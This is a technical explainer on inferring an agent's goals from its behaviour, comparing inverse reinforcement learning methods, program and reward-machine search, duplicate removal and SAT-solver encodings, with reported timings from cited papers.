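PolicyWalk saves computation by reusing its last policy. At each step it changes the reward slightly and checks whether any action is now better than the one the old policy chooses. If none is, the old policy is still optimal. Otherwise the algorithm updates it by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a few rounds are typically enough. The result is as accurate as planning from scratch, but the saving depends on successive rewards being similar, and a small change to a program's text can change the reward a lot.

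An investigator who knows the agent's complete policy can do better. Ramachandran and Amir use the fact that the values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards:

V = (I − γT)⁻¹R

where R lists the reward in each state, T is the table of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. The inverse doesn't depend on the candidate, so she needs to compute it only once. For each program she multiplies it by the new rewards and checks whether any action in any state beats the agent's own. If none does, the policy is optimal. With 64 states this takes about 4,900 small steps, a tenth of the work of value iteration. It doesn't work with trajectories alone, which leave parts of the policy blank. With reward machines, each candidate has its own product and therefore its own inverse.

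ValueWalk, a method by Bajgar and colleagues, avoids planning by proposing Q-values and computing, in a single pass, the rewards that would produce them. With 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, while PolicyWalk took 246 seconds. The two methods' samples matched on the 9-state grid where the researchers compared them. ValueWalk speeds up ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help a search over programs, because the rewards it computes are arbitrary lists of numbers and very few such lists are the output of a short program.

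### Faster tests that let wrong goals through

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, replaces the planner with a neural network that learns Q-values alongside the reward. On three control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it finished in 1 to 5 minutes, while ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. Bajgar and colleagues also ran AVRIL on a 3-by-3 grid with a reward of 10 in the goal corner and a penalty of 30 in an unsafe cell. Its reward estimate for the unsafe cell was no worse than for most others, because the demonstrations never entered that cell and the method had no model of the environment. Adding a model fixed this. AVRIL's estimates were also overconfident, giving the true rewards of both cells extremely low probability. ValueWalk's results showed that even a mildly negative reward in the goal corner fitted the behaviour, since an agent may head for the exit only to escape something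 worse.

Comparing the agent's trajectory with a batch of others takes less computation than planning. The test rejects a candidate if any trajectory in the batch earns more than the agent's, so a wrong goal can pass if the batch lacks a trajectory that would rule it out. In the coffee example, any route to the office shorter than 16 steps rules out `at_office`, but a robot that moves at random in four directions finds one only about once in 1.3 million attempts. With 10,000 random trajectories, `at_office` has a more than 99% chance of passing. Importance sampling, which Zhou and Li use in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, reweights the batch but cannot add a missing route.

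Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the expert's states from other states and prefer programs that help it do so. But a program can separate expert states from random ones without being the goal. The coffee robot has coffee in nine of the 16 states it passes through. If a random walker has it in 2% of states, `has_coffee` correctly classifies 77% of an equal mix of expert and random states. The true goal is satisfied only in the last of the 16 states, so it correctly classifies about 53%. This approach would rank `has_coffee` well above the true goal, although a robot rewarded at every step for having coffee would never end the episode by delivering it.

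Zhou and Li's method for symbolic reward machines guards against this by comparing the expert with an agent that is learning from the inferred reward. An agent that learned from `has_coffee` would keep the coffee, and its trajectories would soon differ from the expert's. According to the theory they draw on, the best possible classifier of this kind contains a reward for which the expert is optimal. But this result assumes that the demonstrations represent the expert's policy well and that the reward is a neural network flexible enough to reach the optimum. A short program usually isn't that flexible.

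Training an agent also brings back the computation that the classifier was supposed to avoid. Zhou and Li trained agents on a 7-by-7 grid with a hidden key and a locked door, using an ordinary reward machine with hand-picked rewards. After five million steps the agents had achieved nothing. A test that relies on training can therefore reject a good goal because the agent failed to learn it.

Quick tests are safest for discarding candidates. If the environment and the agent are both deterministic, and the agent is optimal, no trajectory from the same start can earn more under the agent's true goal than the agent's own trajectory. Comparing trajectories will therefore never discard the true goal, and planning can reject the wrong goals that remain. Suppose the comparison takes a microsecond and one program in a thousand survives it. The six-operator search on the 4-by-4 grid then takes about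 four hours instead of 87 days, and the investigator can still claim to have ruled out every program not on her final list. She could not claim this after filtering with the classifier, which might have discarded the coffee goal and kept `has_coffee`.

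## Discarding programs before testing: types, sketches, symmetry and duplicates

An investigator can also shorten the search by generating fewer candidate programs. Leaving out only meaningless programs and duplicates doesn't weaken her conclusion about rival goals. But some of the largest savings come from leaving out programs that express real goals, and her conclusion then covers fewer goals.

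### Types

A type says what kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a yes/no answer, and each operator accepts only certain types. In the toy grammar, suppose that `and` and `or` accept only yes/no values, that `plus` accepts only numbers, and that the whole program has to give a yes/no answer. Then `0`, `1` and `plus` cannot appear anywhere, because no operator turns a number into a yes/no answer. That leaves two operators and three leaves, so the number of programs with five operators falls from 159,468,750 to

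Catalan(5) × 2⁵ × 3⁶ = 42 × 32 × 729 = 979,776

Testing only the well-typed programs takes under three hours instead of 18 days, at a hundredth of a second each. The number of programs still grows exponentially, but the growth factor falls from 60 to 24. The typed search can cover eight operators in the 2.4 years that the untyped search takes to cover six.

The types also remove the constant rewards `0` and `1`, so a search that stops at its first success can no longer return either.

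But restricting programs by type can exclude sensible goals along with nonsense. If "yes" counts as 1, then `at_office plus has_coffee` is a sensible reward, worth 2 in the office with coffee and 1 for either alone. The yes/no rule discards it along with `0 and has_coffee`, so an investigator who uses the rule can conclude only that no other yes/no goal fits the behaviour.

### Sketches

With a sketch, a person writes most of the program but leaves some details blank, and the computer searches only for values to fill them. Zhou and Li take this approach in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*. In DoorKey, the easiest of their three tasks, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. Their sketch has five blanks, which set the rewards or penalties for reaching the goal, unlocking the door, closing it, picking up the key, and dropping the key before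 using it.

Zhou and Li also constrain the values that can fill the blanks. They require the rewards for picking up the key and dropping it to add up to zero or less. If picking up the key earned a reward of 4 and dropping it earned −1, the agent could gain 3 each time it picked up the key and dropped it again, and it would have no reason to go near the door. Another constraint is that no event may earn more than reaching the goal.

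If each blank could take ten values, the five blanks would allow 100,000 programs, and the twelve blanks in the hardest task would allow a trillion. Zhou and Li let the blanks take any real value, so they cannot list the programs at all and sample them instead. A neural network called the sampler sets a bell curve for each blank. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an agent in training. Each round of the method goes as follows:

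1. The agent acts in the maze, and the program at the centre of the bell curves computes its rewards.
2. The agent learns from those rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. The sampler draws 16 programs, and the method runs each of them on the agent's trajectories.
4. The discriminator gets better at recognising the expert. The sampler moves its bell curves towards programs whose high-reward trajectories the discriminator mistakes for the expert's, and a penalty pushes it back if the centre breaks a constraint.

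Running 16 programs on every trajectory would be slow, because the sketches search the agent's past, for example to check whether it has already unlocked the door. These checks do not depend on how the blanks are filled, so Zhou and Li run them once per trajectory and reuse the results for all 16 programs.

The two harder tasks are KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key and then fetches a ball from a locked room, and ObstructedMaze, where boxes hide the keys and other balls block the doors. With ten demonstrations per task, agents trained with the method succeeded after fewer steps than agents trained on the environment's own reward, which comes only at the end. Two standard methods that learn a neural network as the reward failed on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The program-based method needed only one demonstration for each of those tasks and about six for ObstructedMaze.

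Zhou and Li then used the completed programs to train new agents in larger mazes. They scaled up from the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid to a 16-by-16 one, from a small KeyCorridor to 10-by-10 and 16-by-16 grids, and from two rooms of ObstructedMaze to nine. In each case the agents again learned faster with the programs than with the environment's own reward.

Zhou and Li measured success by whether the new agents finished the task, so these experiments show that the completed program is a good reward for training, but not that it is the expert's reward. Different values in the blanks could train equally good agents, and the method returns only the values at the centre of its bell curves.

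To see how much the inferred values contributed, Zhou and Li also filled the blanks with random values that satisfied the constraints. In the large DoorKey maze, these programs still trained agents faster than the environment's own reward did, but not as fast as programs with the inferred values. So in this task, a good part of the improvement came from the sketch and constraints that a person had written before the search began. In KeyCorridor, the random values did worse than the environment's own reward. In ObstructedMaze, they did well early in training, but performance tended to decline later.

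Zhou and Li chose the events, the conditions and the way the program uses the past, so the method never searched over the program's structure. They tried three sketches for ObstructedMaze, all written by hand, and name reducing this human effort as future work. Writing sketches by hand is reasonable when designing a reward for a known task, but a sketch assumes much of the answer when the aim is to learn what an unfamiliar agent wants. If an agent in the DoorKey maze cares most about holding the key and reaches the goal tile only incidentally, the constraint that nothing earns more than the goal rules out its true reward, however many demonstrations the investigator collects.

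In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li replaced the sketch with a reward machine, also drawn by hand with the rewards left blank. The machine's transitions can count past events. With the same hand-picked rewards, agents in KeyCorridor learned better from this machine than from an ordinary reward machine. They learned better still when Zhou and Li changed two of those rewards, and best when the rewards were inferred.

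Without any constraints, the 2022 method needed more training to solve DoorKey and performed poorly in KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. Zhou and Li then kept only the constraints on whether a reward is positive or negative, and dropped those that compare one reward with another. The agents did about as well as with the full set, and in KeyCorridor they learned faster. Zhou and Li conclude that the comparisons had excluded some good values. In the 2021 experiments, the same change had made training in KeyCorridor less stable. A constraint that helps one method can therefore hinder another, and an investigator cannot tell from a successful run which good rewards her constraints have excluded.

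### Symmetry

Many programs differ only in the order of their parts. `at_office and has_coffee` means the same as `has_coffee and at_office`, so a search can put the predicates and operators in a fixed order and reject any program whose left operand comes after its right one in that order. It can also ignore grouping, because `a and (b and c)` means the same as `(a and b) and c`. Fixing the order of operands reduces the coffee goal's copies at length 2 from 12 to 3, and also ignoring grouping leaves 1.

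| Programs the search keeps | Number with five operators |
|---|---|
| All programs in the untyped grammar | 159,468,750 |
| Yes/no programs only | 979,776 |
| One for each choice of operand order | 50,904 |
| One for each choice of order and grouping | 12,412 |
| One for each distinct function | 18 |

The yes/no rule is the only one in this table that can remove a goal. The methods in the later rows remove only duplicate programs, so they don't weaken the investigator's claim.

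Duplicate reward machines come from renaming the nodes, which can be done in six ways for a four-node machine. Of the 4,294,967,296 transition tables with four nodes and four labels, 3,857,756,160 let the machine reach every node from the start. These tables describe 642,959,360 different machines, each of which appears six times. The remaining tables contain nodes that the machine never enters, so they only repeat smaller machines. Testing one table per machine takes about 74 days instead of 16 months. With five nodes, each machine appears 24 times, so removing duplicates cuts the number of tables by a larger factor, but the fifth node still multiplies the number of different machines by about 5,500.

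A search needs a rule that picks one naming without first building all six. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) number the nodes in the order a breadth-first search visits them. The search follows the transitions out of the start in a fixed order of labels, numbers each new node as it arrives, and then does the same from node 2, node 3 and so on. They prove that every machine has exactly one such numbering, provided that the start leads to every node and no two transitions out of a node carry the same label. The rule therefore keeps exactly one copy of each machine.

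Their earlier rule required every trajectory to visit nodes in increasing order. It missed some copies when the automaton had two routes to the goal, because no single trajectory passed through the nodes on both routes. The new rule does not depend on trajectories. They give it to the solver as a constraint during the search, because building whole automata and then rejecting them takes a lot of computation. They report that breaking symmetry this way speeds up learning.

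### What other restrictions save, and what they exclude

The automata in these experiments closely resemble reward machines. Their transitions have conditions such as "coffee but not office", and two nodes represent success and failure. A reinforcement learning agent explores a maze, and whenever the current automaton misclassifies a trajectory, a logic solver searches for a new one. The solver starts with the fewest nodes and adds a node each time no automaton fits. The agent observes when it has succeeded or failed, so this problem is easier than inferring a goal from behaviour alone, but the search space is much the same.

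Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how the solver's total time changed as they lifted or added restrictions. Their standard setting bans cycles, so the automaton can never return to a node it has left. It also compresses trajectories by deleting steps where nothing happens and merging repeated observations. The tasks are taking coffee to an office, taking coffee and mail there, and visiting four places in order. The times are averages in seconds.

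| Task | Nodes | Standard | Relevant events only | Cycles allowed | No compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Coffee and mail | 6 | 18.9 | 1.5 | 775 | 9,315 |
| Four places | 6 | 163 | 9.2 | 1,962 | every run timed out |

The times with cycles vary a lot between runs, but the restrictions clearly matter far more for six nodes than for four. For coffee and mail, compression alone cuts the solver's time from over two and a half hours to 19 seconds.

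Each of these restrictions can exclude real goals, unlike a rule for naming nodes. Compression prevents the search from finding a goal such as "see the coffee twice in a row". Shehab and colleagues make a related assumption about repeated labels. A ban on cycles excludes any patrol that starts again after the last room. Limiting the events to the relevant ones requires the investigator to know what the agent cares about, which is usually what she is trying to find out.

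A wrong restriction can lengthen the search. In another version of the coffee task, the robot drops its coffee when it steps on a decoration and has to go back for more, so the smallest correct automaton has a cycle. Banning cycles increased the solver's time from 0.6 seconds to an average of 13.9 seconds in the runs that finished, and some runs produced no automaton. For the version with coffee and mail, the solver took 312 seconds with cycles allowed, while more than half of the 20 runs without cycles produced no automaton.

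Even with the standard restrictions, solving time rises steeply with the number of nodes in the automaton. In a 39-by-39 grid where the agent gathers materials and visits workshops, the solver took on average about 0.2 seconds for automata with three nodes and 2 seconds for those with five. It took 61 seconds for one with six nodes, between 2,100 and 3,000 seconds for two with seven, and 6,179 seconds for one with eight. The last three averages understate the solving time because they leave out runs that reached the two-hour limit, including 9 of the 20 runs for the eight-node automaton.

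### Duplicates

Fixing the order and grouping of operands still leaves duplicates such as `at_office and (at_office or has_coffee)`, which is equivalent to `at_office`. Bottom-up search can catch these. It starts from the leaves and builds longer programs out of shorter ones it has stored. Before storing a new program, it runs the program on a fixed set of inputs and discards it if a stored program gives the same output on every input. Two such programs are called observationally equivalent on that set. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) traces the idea to Hennessy and Milner's 1980 work on concurrent programs.

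In the typed toy grammar, the inputs can be all eight combinations of yes and no for the three predicates. The search then runs as follows:

| Operators | Programs built | New functions stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 72 | 8 |
| 3 | 168 | 0 |
| 4 | 192 | 1 |
| 5 | 140 | 0 |

The search builds 593 programs instead of more than a million and ends with 18 functions, all the yes/no functions that `and` and `or` can make from three predicates. The coffee goal is one of the eight that first appear with two operators. The last to appear is "at least two of the three", which needs four. Programs with three operators add no new functions, so a search that stopped the first time it found nothing new would miss it.

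Discarding a program also removes every longer program that contains it, so the investigator needs to know that she loses no function. *EcoSearch* (2024) argues that she doesn't, because a program's output depends only on the outputs of its parts. She can replace any part with a stored equivalent of the same length or shorter, and the whole program still gives the same output. The search therefore keeps at least one version of every function. However, the replacement must have the same type. In a building without decorations, for example, `nothing_broken` is always true and gives the same reward as `1`, but `and` accepts only `nothing_broken`.

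This method works in bottom-up search because the search can run every program it builds. As *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* (2023) points out, a top-down search works mostly with unfinished programs, which it cannot run, so it has to use weaker checks.

Fragments of some programs are also hard to compare. In code that changes its variables as it runs, a fragment may receive values that never occur when the program starts. *The SemGuS Toolkit* (2024) therefore lists how to discard duplicates in such code as an open research question. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* describes a similar difficulty with fragments that read a local variable, because the search cannot run them without the variable's value. A search over reward code with variables, and not just over expressions, will run into both problems.

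### Why the gain shrinks as predicates are added

With three predicates, the 979,776 programs contain about 54,000 copies of each function on average. This saving depends on there being so few functions to express. As the grammar gains predicates, the programs with five operators express many more functions:

| Predicates | Programs with five operators | Distinct functions | Programs per function |
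|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 979,776 | 18 | 54,432 |
| 4 | 5,505,024 | 160 | 34,400 |
| 5 | 21,000,000 | 1,727 | 12,200 |
| 6 | 62,705,664 | 13,772 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 1,344,000,000 | 1,449,844 | 930 |

Going from three predicates to ten multiplies the number of programs by about 1,400 and the number of functions by about 80,000. With very many predicates, the six leaves of a program are almost always different, so nearly all duplicates are programs that reorder or regroup the same leaves. The number of programs per function then levels off at about 176. With ten predicates and a hundredth of a second per test, removing duplicates still shortens testing from about five months to four hours. But each extra predicate adds more testing time than the figures for the toy grammar suggest.

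Bottom-up search can be too slow to find longer programs in richer languages, even when it removes duplicates. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) reports that removing even a few programs early speeds up the search considerably, because the search builds later programs by combining the stored ones in many ways. On a text-editing task in the same paper, a search that removed duplicates still had not found the target program after 20 minutes.

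### Merging rival goals by mistake

Whether it is safe to remove duplicates depends on the inputs used to compare programs. In ordinary program synthesis, a user supplies a few inputs with the outputs she wants, and any program that produces those outputs will do, so comparing programs on those inputs is enough. In goal inference, comparing programs only on the states in the demonstrations is unsafe, because planning also uses the rewards in states that the agent never visited, and two programs that agree on the demonstrations can disagree there.

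In the earlier example, the robot makes a detour for coffee on its way to the office and breaks nothing, so only three combinations of the predicates occur. At first only `nothing_broken` is true, then `has_coffee` is true as well, and at the end all three are. On these states alone, the 18 functions fall into three groups. A search that starts with the shortest programs keeps `nothing_broken`, `has_coffee` and `at_office`, and discards the coffee goal as a copy of `at_office`.

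Planning then rules out all three, since none of them would lead a robot to make the detour and then end the episode at the office. Although her search covered every program up to the stated length, the investigator would wrongly conclude that no yes/no program in her grammar explains the behaviour. Taking coffee to the office and taking it there without breaking anything both explain it, but the search merged these goals with `at_office`.

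She avoids this by comparing programs on every state that the agent could reach from its starting states under any policy. Two programs that give the same reward in all those states also give every policy the same value, so planning would accept both or reject both. For reward machines, she follows both machines at once through the environment and checks that they always give the same reward. In the patrol grid, two machines with four nodes each give at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations of cell and nodes to check.

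Merging functions that agree on all reachable states is safe only for the environment in which she compares them. In a building without decorations, the robot can never break anything, so the 18 functions reduce to five. The two versions of the coffee goal become one, because nothing the robot could do there would tell them apart. In a building with decorations, one version would lead the robot around the decorations and the other might not.

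Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe the same problem with a maze in which the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee. From that maze alone, their method would learn an automaton that mentions only the office. They learned each office task from 50 randomly generated mazes so that the agent would also meet offices it could reach without coffee. An investigator who cannot choose the mazes can keep a list of the programs she merged under each program she tests. The list takes memory but no extra planning. If the agent moves to a new building, she can return to the list and test the programs that now differ.

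## Consistency constraints and SAT solvers: recovering reward machines from policies

Removing duplicates still leaves a long list of candidates. An investigator looking for reward machines can often avoid testing them one by one. She writes down the constraints a machine must satisfy to be consistent with the agent's behaviour, passes them to a SAT solver, and computes rewards only for machines that satisfy them. A single difference in behaviour can rule out billions of machines before she plans with any of them.

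### What one negative example rules out

In the patrol task, the agent heads for A after the label history B and for C after AB, even from the same cell. This difference is a negative example, so the two histories must lead to different nodes.

Write δ(u, B) for the node that follows node u when the machine reads B. A machine breaks the constraint if δ(u₀, B) is the same node as δ(δ(u₀, A), B). Among transition tables with four nodes, a quarter keep the machine in u₀ on A. These all break the constraint, because both histories then end with the same move from the same node. In the other three quarters, the two moves on B lead to the same node a quarter of the time. The share of tables ruled out is

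1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16

or about 1.9 billion of the 4.3 billion.

Plain enumeration would have to apply the same check to every table. A SAT solver instead fills in a table a few entries at a time. Once it sets δ(u₀, A) = u₀, the constraint fails whatever the other 15 entries are, so the solver can discard over a billion tables at once. Modern solvers also record which combination of entries caused a failure, so that they don't try it again.

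Researchers who work on learning temporal formulas use "negative example" differently, to mean a trajectory that violates the goal. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) points out that demonstrations typically include no such trajectories. The pairs used here come from the agent's normal behaviour, so the investigator doesn't need to see the agent fail.

### The encoding

For every two nodes i and j and every label k, Shehab and colleagues give the solver a yes/no variable b(i, k, j), which is true if label k takes the machine from i to j. With four nodes and four labels, that makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 variables. One group of constraints requires exactly one next node for each node and label. Another covers the negative examples. For B and AB, it says that for no nodes i and j may these three variables all be true:

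b(0, B, j), b(0, A, i), b(i, B, j)

If B and AB led to the same node, B would lead to some node j, and AB would lead to j by way of some node i. With four choices for each of i and j, this negative example becomes 16 small constraints. A pair of histories with six labels each would need 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, constraints if written out the same way. An encoder can avoid this by adding variables for the node reached after each part of a history, but encoding hundreds of thousands of pairs still takes time.

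The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with one node and ask the solver for a table that satisfies all the constraints.
2. If there is none, add a node and ask again.
3. Once a table exists, compute rewards for it.

Every failure in step 2 proves that no machine of that size is consistent, so the first machine found has the fewest possible nodes. The problem is NP-complete in general, and such a proof can take a very long time, but it doesn't for the patrol task.

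To find other reward machines of the same size, Shehab and colleagues keep adding a constraint that excludes the solution just found and rerunning the solver until no solutions are left. In the patrol task this gave six solutions, all the true machine with its nodes renamed. A rule for numbering nodes like the one Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use would have left only one of them.

### Computing the rewards afterwards

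The solver returns transitions without rewards. Finding the rewards is then an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem on the product of cells and nodes. Under the entropy assumption, the policy and the rewards satisfy

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − V(s)

where s is now a pair of cell and node, and r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a there. The investigator knows the left-hand side, and the unknown rewards and values appear on the right without being multiplied together. So she has a set of linear equations to solve and doesn't need to plan again for every trial value. The patrol machine has 16 unknown rewards (one for each node and label) and at most 64 unknown values, with up to 256 equations connecting them.

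The equations don't determine the rewards completely, because they still hold after adding 1 to every reward and 1/(1 − γ) to every value. So the size of the rewards is partly a matter of convention, even when the solver has found the only possible transitions.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* starts from more information, because the agent observes its rewards and the solver looks for the smallest machine that reproduces them. Until the agent receives a nonzero reward, a one-node machine that always gives 0 fits all its observations. An investigator who sees only the policy can rule out such a machine with a single negative example.

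### Solver times with known labels

Shehab and colleagues ran the method on four tasks using the Z3 solver. They computed the agent's optimal policy from the true reward machine, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, then gave the method that policy for all label histories up to a certain length, which they call the depth.

| Task | States | Nodes allowed | Depth | Negative examples | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
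| Patrol, with non-stuttering | 16 | 4 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol, without it | 16 | 4 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stacking blocks in three configurations | 60 | 3 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stacking while avoiding a configuration | 60 | 4 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

The optional non-stuttering constraint requires that if a label brings the machine into a node, repeating the label leaves it there. The histories AAAB and AB then lead to the same node, so the method can shorten every run of equal labels to one label and keep only the shortest version of each negative example. In the patrol task, this leaves about one negative example in 23.

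The solver times don't include the time to encode the constraints. According to Shehab and colleagues, non-stuttering saves most of its time during encoding and makes the whole procedure orders of magnitude faster. Anyone who planned a search from the solver times alone would therefore underestimate how long it takes.

The constraint also shrinks the search space. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways for a label to map the four nodes to next nodes, but only 41 are non-stuttering. With four labels, that leaves 41⁴ = 2,825,761 tables instead of 4.3 billion. Plain enumeration could check all of them against the negative examples, so the patrol task is not a hard test for a SAT solver.

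Non-stuttering excludes any goal that depends on how long the agent stays somewhere, such as waiting in room A for two steps before going to B. Shehab and colleagues recommend this constraint when the investigator knows beforehand that duration doesn't matter. If she only assumes this, she has to state that assumption as part of her conclusion.

The hallway task uses the same reward machine on a 3-by-3 grid with corridor cells, labelled H, between the rooms. To reach the last node, the machine must read AHBHC instead of ABC, so the investigator needs longer histories even though the grid is smaller. At depth 9, the method again found only the true machine and its renamings.

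In the stacking tasks, three blocks are stacked in up to three piles, which gives 60 configurations. An action takes the top block from one pile and puts it on another. The robot must build configurations a, b and c in that order, and every other configuration has the label I. The solver found two machines with three nodes, the true machine and its one renaming.

The 60-state tasks took less solver time than the 9-state one. Unlike a planner, the solver works with labels and nodes, not directly with states. The states affect its work only through the negative examples, which can be few even in a larger environment if most states share a label. But the method still requires the agent's policy in all those states, and in these experiments the researchers computed that policy themselves.

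### How long the histories must be

A machine may fit every history up to six steps and fail on a longer one. Shehab and colleagues prove that checking histories up to a depth of

|S| × u_max²

is always enough, where |S| is the number of states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes in the true machine. For the patrol task, this is 16 × 4² = 256.

In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run through the environment side by side. At each step, the situation consists of the agent's cell, the true machine's node and the candidate's node, so there are at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 situations. A history with more than 256 steps must pass through one of them twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same cell with both machines in the same nodes. If two long histories together show that the candidate is wrong, repeated cutting reduces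 them to two histories of at most 256 steps each that also show it.

In their experiments, Shehab and colleagues used histories of depth 8 or 9, although the guarantee requires 144 in the hallway task and 540 or 960 in the two stacking tasks. They explain that a smaller depth is enough if all the remaining solutions are policy-equivalent, for example because they are renamings of one machine. Longer histories can remove candidates but never add them, and they never remove the true machine, so if only one machine is left, it must be the true one.

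This argument requires the true machine to be among the initial candidates. Suppose a patrol agent goes to a charging point in room A after its tenth round and stays there. A round takes at least four steps, so nothing unusual happens in the first six steps. At that depth, a search with up to four nodes returns only the ordinary patrol machine. With 256 steps, the investigator would find that no machine with four or fewer nodes fits and would have to allow more.

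But she could not collect all the histories of 256 steps, because their number grows exponentially with length. The agent can move from most cells to several others, and under the entropy assumption it takes every action with nonzero probability. In the 4-by-4 grid, Shehab and colleagues counted 6,895 histories of cells at a depth of 6 and about 382,000 at a depth of 9, so each extra step multiplied the number by about 3.8. At that rate there would be about 10¹⁴⁹ at a depth of 256. Knowing the labels reduces the number of distinct histories, because many sequences of cells share the same sequence of labels, but the growth is still exponential.

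### When the labels are unknown

In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues drop the assumption that the investigator knows which cells belong to which room. The solver gets another yes/no variable for each pair of label and cell, which is true if the cell has that label. In the patrol grid this adds 4 × 16 = 64 variables to the 64 for transitions. Negative examples are now pairs of cell sequences. Each pair's constraint requires the two label sequences, given the labels the solver has chosen for the cells, to lead to different nodes. The researchers fix the label of one cell, which removes some of the renamings. The depth that guarantees a correct answer is still |S| × u_max².

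At a depth of 6, solving the constraints took 2,350 seconds with unknown labels, compared with 0.81 seconds for the same task and depth with known labels. The two runs also used different negative examples, and the search with unknown labels had many more solutions to list. The same machine and labelling can appear under at most 36 sets of names, so at least 32 of the 1,152 solutions at this depth differ in more than their names.

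At a depth of 9, only renamings of the true solution remained, even when the rooms had irregular shapes, like Tetris pieces. But the computing requirements had risen steeply. The 414 million negative examples took up 24.76 GB, and the run took about 7,186 seconds (two hours).

The solver used only a sample of the 414 million constraints, although Shehab and colleagues call this run exhaustive. They grouped the negative examples by the cell where the histories end and drew 5,000 at random from each group. With 16 cells, that is at most 80,000, or about one in 5,000. The two hours therefore don't show how long the full problem would take to solve.

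Leaving out constraints is much safer than leaving out candidates, because it may keep wrong machines on the list but cannot remove the true one. Here the list contained only renamings of one solution, so the other 414 million constraints could not have changed it.

The investigator must still specify the number of labels. The patrol experiment allowed four, which may be too few if the agent also cares about one particular cell of room A, because that cell needs its own label. Shehab and colleagues note that having as many labels as cells is always enough. In the patrol grid, that would mean 16 labels and 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, transition tables for four-node machines.

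They describe their method as the first to learn both the labelling function and the reward machine from state sequences alone. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* had already learned a machine and the events that drive it from visual demonstrations, without predefined labels. Unlike that earlier method, the 2026 method can list every combination of machine and labelling that fits, at least on a small grid.

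### Choosing which histories to examine

Most long histories reveal nothing new. If the extra steps leave the true machine in the same node, they produce no new negative example. The investigator doesn't know the true machine, but she can look for histories on which the remaining candidates disagree. Shehab and colleagues do this in rounds:

1. Solve the constraints at a modest depth and draw a sample of the solutions.
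2. Search at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and that some candidate sends to the same node.
3. For each pair, count how many of the sampled candidates send the two histories to the same node and how many to different nodes. The pair's score is the smaller of the two counts, so the best pairs split the sample in half.
4. Look up the agent's policy after the 250 best pairs, and add those where it differs to the negative examples.
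5. Solve again. Stop if all the solutions are renamings of one machine and labelling, and otherwise go one step deeper.

When a pair of histories splits the candidates in half, the investigator can rule out one half only if the agent behaves differently after the two histories, which makes the pair a negative example. If the agent behaves the same after both, the investigator learns nothing, because an agent can behave the same in two different nodes. This makes the search slower than a binary search, where either answer halves the list.

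The patrol runs with this method started at a depth of 6 and continued to 13. The times are averages over ten runs.

| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Final depth | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find negative examples | 27 seconds | 1,128 seconds |
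| Solver time | 7,159 seconds | 2,417 seconds |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |
| Solutions left | 36 | 36 |

Choosing histories reduced memory use by a factor of about 170 but only halved the time. The starting problem, at a depth of 6, took 2,350 of the 2,417 seconds of solver time, and all the later rounds together took just over a minute. To save much more time, the method would have to start from shorter histories, which leave more candidates.

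Shehab and colleagues tried this with a warehouse task on another 4-by-4 grid, where a robot goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. At a starting depth of 3, more than 150,000 solutions fitted, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. When they scored the pairs with 100 candidates, all 15 runs reached the true solution by a depth of 12. With 50 candidates, they reached it by a depth of 18. Choosing pairs at random produced no useful constraint even at a depth of 20.

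The published procedure solves the constraints again in every round, so a solution left out of the 10,000 it keeps can return later. If it only filtered those 10,000, it might already have dropped the true solution, which would be a serious gap. The investigator used the 10,000 solutions only to help choose the histories, and her claim rests on the final run of the solver, which covers all candidates.

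The method doesn't always finish. Of 30 patrol runs, 96.6% had reached the true solution by a depth of 13 when the method used 200 candidates to score pairs, and 83.3% had when it used 100. When it chose pairs at random, an average of 378 solutions remained. An unfinished run still gives a correct list of the solutions the constraints allow, provided the solver has found them all.

Choosing histories also requires more access to the agent, because the investigator has to be able to find out what it would do after a history she picks. This is easy if she can run the agent in a simulator, but recordings may not contain the histories she needs.

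### Policies estimated from recordings

So far the investigator has known the agent's exact action probabilities. With only recordings, she has to estimate them, and small errors matter a great deal. Suppose the agent turns left half the time after each of two histories, and she has seen it act 100 times after each. The two counts of left turns will be equal only about 6% of the time. If she treated every difference as a negative example, she would nearly always conclude that the histories lead to different nodes, though they may lead to the same one.

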